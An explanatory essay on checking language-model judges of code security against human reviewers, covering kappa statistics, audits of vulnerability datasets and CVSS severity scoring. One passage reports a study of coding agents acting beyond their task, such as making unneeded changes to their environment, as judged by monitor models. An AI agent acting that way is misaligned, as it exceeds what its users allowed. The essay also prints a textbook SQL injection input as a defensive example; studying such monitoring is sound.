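# Validating language model judges of code security when expert reviewers disagree

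## What does a judge of code security decide, and how is agreement measured?

A judge of code security is a language model that reads code, or a report about code, and returns a decision about its security. It may decide that a function contains a flaw, that a warning from a scanning tool is a false alarm, or that a reported flaw deserves a "high" rating. Companies and researchers use judges because models and tools now produce code and warnings faster than people can read them. The usual way to check a judge before relying on it is to give the same items to human reviewers and count how often the judge gives their answer. But reviewers, even experienced ones, often disagree with one another. A judge cannot match two reviewers who answered differently, so its score depends partly on the reviewers.

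*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 42 studies of language model judges in software engineering. It describes a judge as a function that takes an item, some criteria and, optionally, a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation. Such a judge need not run the code. Of these studies, 27 concerned generated code and only one concerned explanations of vulnerabilities. The search ended in August 2025, before most of the security judges described below appeared, so the practice of checking such judges is new.

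### One flaw, from code to severity

Take a function that looks up a customer's invoice in a database:

```python
def find_invoice(db, customer, number):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND number = '" + number + "'")
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function builds its query in SQL, a database language, by joining pieces of text. Given an ordinary invoice number, it returns one invoice belonging to one customer. But if `number` comes straight from a web form, a visitor can type `7' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after the 7 ends the text value early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition becomes "this customer and invoice 7, or a equals a". SQL evaluates AND before OR, and a always equals a, so the query returns every invoice of every customer. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard reference entry for this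 mistake, explains the same attack. It recommends parameterized queries, in which the program sends the command and the user's values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command.

CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of mistake that the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains. Number 89 is SQL injection. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as a specific instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product, which an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the only caller of `find_invoice` is the company's own billing program, passing customer names and invoice numbers that it generated itself, the weakness is present but nobody outside can exploit it. A reviewer who sees only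 these four lines of code cannot tell whether this is the case, and two careful reviewers may answer differently because they imagine different callers.

A vulnerability found in a released product can receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that the identifier lets two parties be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many CVE records can belong to one CWE class. For example, CVE-2026-1207 is a SQL injection in Django, a Python framework for building websites. According to Django's February 2026 release notice, the flaw is in a niche feature for querying map images, and an attacker could inject SQL if a developer passed untrusted input as the number that selects a band of the image.

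A judge also decides how severe a flaw is. Django's team rated this one "high" under its own policy. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-1207* (2026), lists a score from the US cybersecurity agency CISA of 5.4 out of 10, or "medium", on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Deciding whether the flaw counted as a vulnerability at all also took some thought. Django's security team explained the day after the release that its policy assumes developers know the risks of passing raw user input to the database layer. It fixed the flaw anyway, because users expect the framework to escape parameters for them.

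### Four tasks

People put four different questions to judges about flaws like these, and good agreement on one question is poor evidence about the others.

An **open verdict** is a decision on whether given code is vulnerable, made without any hint of a known flaw. A judge that receives only `find_invoice` has to give one. Benchmarks of generated code depend on open verdicts because the code is new and nobody has documented its flaws. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses such a judge on RiskyPy, a set of Python programming tasks, because scoring the results with static analyzers (programs that scan code for suspicious patterns without running it) would have been circular. The researchers built the tasks so that these analyzers flag the solutions, and several of the methods under test take guidance from the same analyzers. In *CIPHER* (2026), which tests cryptographic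 code, the judge picks labels from a list of 58 vulnerability types and points to the evidence. It does so several times per program, and a majority vote decides.

In **known-flaw matching**, the judge decides whether a reported finding describes an already documented flaw. Researchers use this to score systems that search for vulnerabilities. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), the judge receives an agent's findings and a vulnerability description that the agent never saw. It then answers yes, no or unknown to whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially mitigated the flaw. The share of "yes" answers measures recall, the fraction of known flaws that the agent found. It does not measure how many of the agent's other findings were wrong, because an unmatched finding may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody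 had recorded. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), which scores agents on 265 code changes with known flaws, notes the same limitation.

Papers differ in what they count as a match. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) asks its judge whether a finding matches the evidence about the known vulnerability, which sounds stricter than asking whether the finding would have led to a fix. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed rule, under which a finding matches if it names the same package version, type of vulnerability and file. Under that rule, a report of a different injection flaw of the same type in the same file would also count as a match.

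**Alert triage** means sorting true from false tool alerts. The judge receives one alert with the surrounding code and decides whether the problem is real. Unlike in an open verdict, the judge is told where to look and what type of flaw to suspect. Triage by a language model appeals to industry because it could save time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that inspecting an alert manually takes 10 to 20 minutes. It found that techniques combining a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of false alerts while keeping most of the real ones. The danger is that the judge may dismiss a real alert, which nobody is likely to look at again. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that general-purpose coding agents can filter out most false alerts but risk suppressing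 real vulnerabilities too.

Judges in vulnerability discovery make the same kind of decision, but about alerts from another language model. In the Node.js project, one stage proposes findings and a judge stage keeps those it judges valid. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) looks for code that breaks the safety guarantees of the Rust programming language. Its judge, Claude Fable 5.2, read the code, the report and the stored evidence for each of 838 findings and decided whether the bug was real, but it did not rerun the programs.

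The last task is **severity rating**. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from bug bounty platforms, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the paper, these platforms receive reports faster than software vendors can sort them. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had five families of models score more than 31,000 CVE entries, prompted by the backlog of unscored entries. Severity ratings have an order, so a measure of agreement should treat rating a critical flaw "high" as a smaller mistake than rating it "low".

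### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a reviewer and a judge each give an open verdict on the same 100 functions, with these invented results:

| | Judge: vulnerable | Judge: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: vulnerable | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Reviewer: secure | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two gave the same answer: 35 + 45 out of 100, or 80%. Some of that would have happened anyway. The reviewer called 40% of the functions vulnerable and the judge called 50% vulnerable. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would still have said "vulnerable" on about 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the functions, and both would have said "secure" on about 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the two covered:

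kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the two assessors' answers were unrelated, given how often each assessor says "vulnerable".

The table shows that the judge is stricter than the reviewer, but neither figure does. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the judge labeled the code "vulnerable" and the reviewer did not. Agreement would still be 80% if the reviewer were the stricter one, though a judge that misses flaws causes quite different problems from one that raises false alarms. The two figures also don't show who was right, or how high a judge could have scored given how much reviewers disagree among themselves.

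Kappa can rise when two reviewers differ more in strictness, even if their raw agreement stays the same. Suppose two reviewers agree on 60 of 100 functions. If one calls 60 functions vulnerable and the other calls 70, chance agreement is 54% and kappa is 0.13. If the second reviewer calls only 30 vulnerable, chance agreement drops to 46% and kappa doubles to 0.26. This happens because kappa measures only how well the reviewers' answers match given each one's overall rate of calling code vulnerable.

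Other tasks need related measures. Weighted kappa suits ordered levels such as severity. It penalizes a disagreement between "low" and "critical" more than one between "high" and "critical", and the researcher chooses the size of the penalties. Fleiss' kappa handles several reviewers, provided the number per item is fixed. Krippendorff's alpha also handles several reviewers, as well as missing answers and ordered levels.

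*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write their own static-analysis checkers, reports Cohen's kappa between its judge and the majority of its human reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa among the three reviewers. Both are sensible choices and look similar, but their values are not directly comparable. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the reviewers' pooled answers, while Cohen's kappa uses each assessor's answers separately. The majority answer of three people is also usually more consistent than any one person's, so a judge may agree better with the majority than the reviewers do with each other without being a better reviewer.

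### When one answer is rare

Raw agreement misleads most when vulnerable functions are rare, as they are in ordinary code. If a reviewer flags 2 functions out of 100 and a judge calls all 100 secure, raw agreement is 98%. Chance agreement is also 98%, because a judge that never answers "vulnerable" will match the reviewer that often whatever the code contains. Kappa is therefore 0, which seems fair, as the judge has shown no ability to find vulnerabilities. If the judge instead flags two functions the reviewer did not flag, raw agreement is still 96%, chance agreement is 96.08%, and kappa is −0.02.

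A real case comes from a neighbouring problem. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, study coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, and look for actions that go beyond the task. For some kinds of misbehaviour a language model reads the agent's log and flags violations. To check these judges, three annotators independently labelled 200 runs, and the majority answer served as the reference label. Each cell below gives raw agreement with the annotators, then kappa:

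| Judge | File reading | Following instructions | Environment integrity | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

The "environment integrity" column covers unneeded changes to the system the agent works in, such as installing packages that the task did not require. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the annotators on 98% of the runs in this column, but its kappa was just below zero. Do and colleagues attribute most of the low kappas to rare labels. In many of the tasks, agents seldom commit these violations, so chance agreement is close to 1 and a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa to zero or below.

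That arithmetic is correct, but it does not make the 98% agreement convincing. Of 200 runs, 98% is 196 agreements and 4 disagreements. If the judge and the annotators had both flagged even one run, with those four disagreements unchanged, kappa would have been about 0.3. Kappa can be negative here only if they never flagged the same run. The same reasoning applies to Gemini-3-Flash in the last two columns.

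If the kappas use the same majority labels as the percentages, the rounded figures for all three judges on environment integrity are consistent only with the annotators having flagged one run out of 200. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged three runs and Gemini-3-Flash flagged fourteen, but neither flagged the one that the annotators did. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators 99.5% of the time, more often than any of the three models.

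The low kappa doesn't prove that the judge is bad, but it can't be dismissed as a quirk of the formula either, because one violation is far too few to show whether a judge can recognize violations. Do and colleagues nevertheless describe agreement on environment integrity as strong, and they use Gemini-3-Flash to report such violations in as many as 53% of runs for one agent. The validation sample cannot support that figure, whichever agreement statistic is used.

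File reading, where the question is whether the agent inspected the files it should have and no others, shows why kappa is useful. The published figures imply that around 30 of the 200 runs had the less common answer, so a judge that always gave the more common one would have scored about 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored about that. Kappa shows how much the judges differed better than these scores do. Gemini-3-Flash's score of 96.5% looks like a modest improvement, but its kappa was 0.85, compared with 0.08 and −0.01 for the other two.

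### What "substantial agreement" means

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" on this scale, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch chose these boundaries by personal judgment and offered no evidence for them. Fleiss proposed another, equally arbitrary set, in which values below 0.40 are "poor" and those above 0.75 are "excellent".

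The same kappa can get a different label depending on the scale used to interpret it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* reports a kappa of 0.361 between its two reviewers and calls it "fair", following Landis and Koch, but it would be poor on Fleiss' scale. *CIPHER* describes any kappa above 0.6 as substantial, and its judge's kappa of 0.772 against expert labels would be excellent on Fleiss' scale.

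The category boundaries are also much more precise than the estimates of kappa. The invented table above gave a kappa of 0.60, at the top of "moderate". Changing the judge's label on one of the 15 functions that it alone called vulnerable would have raised kappa to 0.62, and a paper could then have reported "substantial agreement". With 100 functions, a rough 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from 0.44 to 0.76, which covers most of both categories.

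A deeper problem is that equally skilled reviewers can get different kappa labels depending on how much of the code is vulnerable. Two reviewers who are each right 85% of the time, on both vulnerable and secure code, and who make mistakes independently will agree on 74.5% of functions regardless of how many are vulnerable. If half the functions are vulnerable, their kappa is 0.49, or "moderate". If only 5% are vulnerable, chance agreement rises from 50% to about 70% and their kappa falls to 0.15, or "slight". A study that draws half its sample from known vulnerable code will therefore tend to report a higher kappa than one that samples ordinary code, even with the same reviewers.

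## How often do reviewers agree on whether code is vulnerable?

When two people with security experience examine the same function alongside the developers' fix, they agree about 80% of the time on whether that function was the source of the flaw, with a kappa of around 0.6. The fix makes this easier than an open verdict because it shows them where to look and what to suspect. The two RiskyPy reviewers assessed newly generated code, which had no fix, and their raw agreement was 66%. Agreement is much higher on narrower questions. Reviewers who have to find a flaw on their own sometimes agree only because nearly all of them missed it.

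### Two teams and the same 70 functions

The most useful evidence comes from audits of datasets that researchers use to train and test vulnerability detectors. One of these datasets, BigVul, contains 188,636 C and C++ functions, about 6% of them labelled vulnerable. Its creators labelled a function vulnerable if it changed in a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixed a known vulnerability. They did not judge each function individually.

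This rule takes little work to apply but is often wrong, because programmers change other things in the same commit. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a commit to the compression library Zstandard that changed four functions. Only one change affected how the program behaves. The other three added debugging messages, yet BigVul labels all four functions vulnerable.

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) measured how common labelling errors are in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*. Two of them independently checked the labels of 70 random functions marked "vulnerable" in each of four datasets. Both had two to five years of security experience from universities and industry. For each BigVul function, they read the public description of the vulnerability, the commit that fixed it and the whole function, and decided whether the changed lines were functionally relevant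 to the reported vulnerability. They did not assess whether an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.627, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, ran a similar audit with a stricter question. Two of the researchers, with three and five years of experience in software security research, each reviewed 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They read the fixing commit and any CVE report, then decided whether the function itself was the source of the vulnerability. They allowed themselves 15 minutes per function, and the work took more than 150 hours. They agreed on 82% of the functions, with a kappa of 0.64, which implies that about 50% agreement would be expected by chance.

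All 70 BigVul functions in the first audit are also among the 100 in the second, so two separate teams have labelled them. Zhang and Chen compared the final answers and found that the teams agreed on 54 of the 70 functions (77.1%). The agreement expected by chance was 48.9%, giving a kappa of 0.55.

Those totals are enough to work out who disagreed with whom. Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of the 70 labels. If Zhang and Chen used the labels as published, a chance agreement of 48.9% is possible only if Risse and colleagues called 26 of the functions vulnerable, and the 16 disagreements must then split 14 to 2:

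| | Risse and colleagues: vulnerable | Risse and colleagues: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues: label correct | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Croft and colleagues: label wrong | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 26 | 44 | 70 |

Most of the disagreement arose because one team accepted more functions than the other. One accepted 38 and the other 26, so they had to disagree on at least 12. They disagreed on 16, which leaves only four disagreements attributable to real differences about which functions were vulnerable.

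The two teams' rules explain at least some of this. Suppose function A passes a bad value to function B, B crashes, and a check in either function would prevent the crash. Risse and colleagues blamed only B, the called function. Croft and colleagues found it hard to say whether the caller should also count, and tentatively marked such cases as correctly labelled. Two equally competent teams could therefore reach opposite answers from the same evidence.

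The 77.1% agreement between the teams probably understates how often they would have agreed on an identical question. But it probably overstates how often one reviewer from each team would have agreed when answering alone, because each team had already discussed its internal disagreements before anyone compared the results. It is hard to say which effect is larger. With only 70 functions, a rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.55 runs from 0.36 to 0.75, so the data don't show that agreement between the teams was any worse than agreement within them.

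### How many of the labels were wrong

Both audits found that the datasets' own labels were much less reliable than the reviewers:

| Dataset | Labels accepted by Croft and colleagues | Labels accepted by Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% |
| Devign | 80% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | not checked | 65% |
| D2A | 29% | not checked |
| Juliet | 100% | not checked |

D2A took its labels from static analyzer warnings that disappeared after a bug fix. Most of those warnings were false alarms. Juliet is the only dataset in the table with no errors, because a program generated its examples to contain particular flaws.

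These error rates cover only functions labelled "vulnerable", not those labelled "secure", but they are high enough to make a validation study unreliable. A judge that agreed with Risse and colleagues on all 100 of their functions would match BigVul's labels on only 39. Croft and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested LineVul, a trained vulnerability detector, on their own samples. Correcting the labels reduced its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A.

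The gap between the teams on Devign, 80% against 47%, is too wide to come from sampling error. Risse and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Croft and colleagues also checked functions labelled "secure", whose labels are more often right. This seems to be a mistake, because Croft and colleagues write that they checked only functions labelled "vulnerable". The second is that the teams treated callers differently, which surely matters but cannot explain the whole gap.

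Risse and colleagues rejected 27 of their 100 Devign labels because the commit had not fixed a security flaw, while Croft and colleagues rejected only 5 of 70 (7%) for that reason. This difference accounts for about 20 of the 33 percentage points between the two teams' results, and it has nothing to do with callers. Devign's creators found their commits by searching commit messages for security-related words. A reviewer often has no CVE report to consult and has to decide whether, say, a crash fixed in 2014 was a security problem or an ordinary bug. Croft and colleagues gave labels the benefit of the doubt when the source contained too little information, which may well explain much of the gap.

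BigVul shows the opposite pattern. Risse and colleagues rejected fewer of its labels than Croft and colleagues did because the fix was wrongly identified (13% against 21%), but twice as many because the fix was real and the function was not vulnerable (48% against 24%). Most BigVul commits come with a CVE record, so the teams had less reason to disagree about whether a vulnerability existed and more reason to disagree about which function contained it. Asking whether a function is vulnerable therefore combines at least two questions, and how much reviewers disagree on each depends on where the code came from.

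### Questions that are easier to agree on

Some published kappas are much higher than 0.6. The highest in this group, 0.962, comes from *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024), which studied whether GitHub's coding assistant makes people write less secure programs. Twenty-five participants, mostly graduate students, each worked on two problems in C. One author and a PhD student with experience in vulnerability analysis then checked the solutions independently and needed to discuss fewer than 5% of cases. If the kappa covers each yes-or-no answer, it implies raw agreement of at least 98%.

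The reviewers had a lot of help. The researchers had designed each problem to invite certain mistakes, and they had drawn up a list of 13 CWE types, of which 11 applied to one problem and 12 to the other. For each solution, the reviewers marked each type as present or absent. The programs were short, and the researchers supplied the surrounding functions, so the reviewers had little reason to make different assumptions about how the code would be called. Rarity did not distort the kappa either, because participants' solutions contained on average about a third of the flaws on the list, so "present" and "absent" were both common answers.

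This shows that reviewers can apply a clear definition to a small program very consistently, but not that they would notice the same flaws without the list. Asare and colleagues acknowledge that other vulnerabilities were possible in these programs. Two reviewers who followed the list perfectly would have agreed on every item and missed any vulnerability that wasn't on it.

*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports a kappa of 0.87 for labelling code review comments rather than the code itself. A keyword search of reviews from two open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt, found 20,995 comments that might be about security. Two of the authors independently labelled a pilot sample of 200, reading each comment with its discussion and the related code. They asked whether the comment was clearly about security and fitted one of a list of CWE definitions.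 When a comment meets these criteria, somebody else has already found and described the problem, and recognising "this calculation can overflow" as a remark about integer overflow is much easier than spotting the overflow in the code.

The kappa is also based on less evidence than the sample size suggests, because only 614 of the 20,995 comments (3%) identified security defects. If the pilot had the same share, it contained about six such comments, and the kappa depends almost entirely on whether the two authors picked out the same six.

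A third very high figure needs even more caution. After deciding which functions were vulnerable, Risse and colleagues judged whether each flaw was recognisable from the function's own code, and they report 98% agreement with a kappa of 0.96. But they concluded that all 151 vulnerable functions needed wider context. If the two reviewers changed labels only where they had disagreed, they never both answered "recognisable from the function alone" for the same function, so kappa on those 151 functions cannot be above zero. Calculating kappa over all 300 functions, with "not vulnerable" as a third answer, does give 0.96. About half the agreement would then come from the earlier round, in which the reviewers had already settled which functions were secure. Their conclusion may be right, but the kappa is poor evidence for it.

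A *vulnerability-inducing commit* is the change that first introduced a flaw into a project. Identifying it shows users which versions are affected. In *VICBench*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) identified these commits for 100 CVEs. One author, who had nine years of programming experience, and a language model agent each traced every flaw through its project's history. They named exactly the same commit in 71 of the 100 cases (kappa 0.707). Because this compares one human with a model, it does not show how often two human reviewers would agree.

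Finding the commit that introduced a vulnerability is difficult. In pac4j, a Java library for logging users in, a programmer wrote code in 2016 that accepted unsigned login tokens. Somebody moved the code to a new file in 2018, and the project fixed it in 2021. Two existing algorithms for tracing flaws went back only as far as the 2018 move, so they would have missed two years of vulnerable versions. A person using the same history tools could easily make the same mistake. The question also has many more possible answers than a yes-or-no verdict, since any earlier commit could have introduced the flaw.

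Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is rare when there are so many possible answers. Lu and colleagues put it at 1.15%, so their kappa is almost the same as their raw agreement. Their VICBench annotators disagreed on 29% of cases and got a kappa of 0.71, while Risse and colleagues' reviewers disagreed on 18% of functions and got 0.64. Kappa is higher for finding the original commit because annotators are less likely to agree by guessing, so the higher value doesn't mean that the task is easier.

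These figures suggest that reviewers agree more when someone else has already decided what to look for and the item contains everything they need to answer. They agree less when they have to decide for themselves which bugs count as security flaws or which of several functions is responsible. Most of the figures in this section are probably also higher because the reviewers were usually coauthors of the same paper and had worked out the criteria together before applying them. Outside reviewers given the same criteria as written instructions might agree less.

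### When reviewers have to find the flaw

In the audits, someone had already reported a vulnerability, and the reviewers only had to decide whether the label was in the right place. Reviewers without such a report must first notice that something is wrong. Several experiments have measured how often they do by planting flaws in code and asking many people to review it.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them working software developers, a Java change of about 140 lines to review, without mentioning security. For 80 reviewers, the change contained a SQL injection much like the one in `find_invoice`. For the other 66, it contained a quantity that the program never checked, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from trusting the user's input, and a reviewer could recognise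 either one from the code shown.

The SQL injection was far easier to find. Of the 80 reviewers who received it, 52 (65%) reported it. Of the other 66, who received the unchecked quantity, only 14 reported it, which is 21%, although the paper's text gives 18%. Reviewers who spotted the SQL injection often said it was a common flaw or that they had seen it before. A negative quantity has no such textbook pattern, so reviewers had to think of the attack themselves.

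The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 reviewers who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Even after this hint, 60 of the 146 reviewers had not found the flaw in the code they reviewed. Eight of those who missed the unchecked quantity mistook an ordinary programming bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check that reviewers were paying attention.

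A second experiment measured the effect of instructions more directly. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review a 160-line Java change for registering users of a website. It contained two flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break. The researchers assigned the reviewers to one of four sets of instructions:

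| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen to fit this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A request to look for security issues made an enormous difference. Checklists added nothing that the researchers could distinguish from chance, even the short one with items that pointed to the two flaws. (For the last cell the paper prints 61%, but 28 of 41 reviewers is 68%.)

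Braz and colleagues say prompted reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, but most readers will take it for a ratio of probabilities. With both flaws and all the prompted groups pooled, detection rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half, which is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions.

The likely reason is that most developers do not focus on security when they review code. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most do not immediately mention security as something they focus on. In the experiments, people who had missed a flaw often said they had been looking at the structure or correctness of the code. One had assumed that someone else would assess security separately.

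In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers with more years of professional development or Java experience did not do significantly better. Those who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 web developers to review a small web application. The more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and none of the 30 found all seven known vulnerabilities.

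That experiment also counted false reports, which the two Java experiments did not use as an outcome. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones too, so some of their apparent skill at finding flaws may be strictness. A reviewer who reports everything suspicious will find more flaws than a more selective colleague with the same knowledge, but will also raise more false alarms.

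### Missed flaws and disputed verdicts

These experiments show a problem with using agreement as a measure of quality. Asking reviewers to look for security issues helped many more of them find the password in the error log, but it also made them agree less often. Only one of the 33 reviewers who received no security instructions found the password. Because almost everyone missed it, two reviewers picked at random from this group would have given the same answer 94% of the time. Among the 41 reviewers whom the researchers asked to look for security issues, 19 found it, so a random pair would have agreed only 49% of the time.

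If a study had validated judges against the first group, a judge that failed to flag the password would have looked excellent, because 32 of the 33 reviewers missed it too.

Reviewers miss a flaw because they don't notice it or don't know that it is a vulnerability, and they usually accept it when somebody points it out. One participant in the 2021 experiment wrote, of the SQL injection, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability." In a disputed verdict, both reviewers have seen the same lines and still disagree. In the argument over callers, for example, neither team of auditors had overlooked anything that the other could point to. Another hour with the code would not have settled the disagreement, because they would first have had to agree on a definition.

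The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Clearer instructions, more time and additional reviewers all help with missed flaws, but majority voting can make matters worse. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has the same 21% chance of finding the unchecked quantity as the 2021 reviewers. The chance that at least one finds it is 51%, but the chance that a majority does is only 12%. A study that uses the majority answer as its reference label would then usually record the vulnerable code as secure, and would do so more often than a study with a single reviewer. Accepting every report would avoid this but would also include every reviewer's false alarms. It is better to show each reported flaw to the other reviewers and ask whether they accept it. Reviewers who may have missed the flaw then give an explicit verdict on it, which others can dispute.

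The two kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. One reviewer who did not report MD5 had expected that the method could be configured elsewhere in the software. Another, who did report the problem with the error log, thought its seriousness depended on whether the people who could read the log could also read the database. The first answer appears in the results as a missed flaw, although it involves an assumption about code the reviewer could not see. A study that records only "vulnerable" or "secure" does not capture such assumptions, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement is due to oversight.

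The audits avoided most of this problem by showing reviewers the fix, so their agreement of roughly 80% mainly reflects disputed verdicts. Open verdicts on unfamiliar code involve both kinds of disagreement, so there is no good reason to expect the audits' figure to apply to them.

### Who the reviewers were

The following table gives the studies that measured agreement. "Not given" means that the paper reports kappa without the raw agreement.

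| Study | Assessors | What they saw | Question | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | Two authors, 2–5 years in security | Function, fix, and vulnerability report or tool warning where there was one | Is the "vulnerable" label accurate? | 70 from each of four datasets | Not given | 0.627 |
| Risse and colleagues | Two authors, 3 and 5 years in security research | Function, fix, any CVE report | Was this function the source of the flaw? | 300 functions | 82% | 0.64 |
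| Zhang and Chen, comparing the two audits | Two teams, after discussion | As above | As above, with slightly different questions | 70 BigVul functions | 77.1% | 0.55 |
| Asare and colleagues | One author and one PhD student | Short C programs | Is each flaw on a fixed list present? | Two problems, 25 participants | Over 95% | 0.962 |
| Yu and colleagues | Two authors | Review comment, discussion, code | Is this comment about a security defect? | 200 comments | Not given | 0.87 |
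| Lu and colleagues | One author and a language model agent | CVE description, fix, project history | Which commit introduced the flaw? | 100 CVEs | 71% | 0.707 |

Few of these reviewers assess software security for a living. The auditors had expertise, and Croft and colleagues' reviewers had gained part of theirs in industry, but all four were researchers checking labels for their own papers. The experiments with planted flaws had many more participants, mostly ordinary developers. Those experiments are good evidence about code review in software companies, but weaker evidence about what a specialist would find.

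Practising security engineers play only a small part in this research. While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two of them, with five and two years of professional security experience, to review the code before reading the checklist. Each found both flaws. They did much better than the developers, but they knew they were looking for security problems, and the researchers had chosen the two flaws partly because they were well known. In VICBench, a principal security engineer with 16 years of experience checked 11 of the 100 final answers and confirmed them all. With a sample that small, more than 20% of the 100 answers could still be wrong. The check also provides little evidence of how often two such engineers would agree if each started from the code, because this engineer was checking settled answers.

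## How far do experts agree on severity?

Even professionals who use the standard severity scale every week often place the same flaw at different levels. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 of them rate flaws from short written descriptions. The published counts, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, imply that two random participants would have chosen the same level for a flaw about 41% of the time and been no more than one level apart about 84% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from raters' own inconsistency rather than differences of opinion, because people who rated a flaw again nine months later often chose a different level.

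### How eight judgements become a score

The scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains. Most of the research concerns version 3, whose basic score depends on eight judgements, called metrics. Each answer except the one on Scope has a numerical weight:

| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
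| Attack Vector | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Does the attack need conditions the attacker doesn't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if Scope is "changed") |
| User Interaction | Must someone else do something, such as open a file? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
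| Scope | Can the attack affect resources outside the vulnerable component's security authority? | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How badly does the attack expose data, alter data or disrupt service? | For each: high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If Scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

loss = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

impact = 6.42 × loss

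exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

score = impact + exploitability

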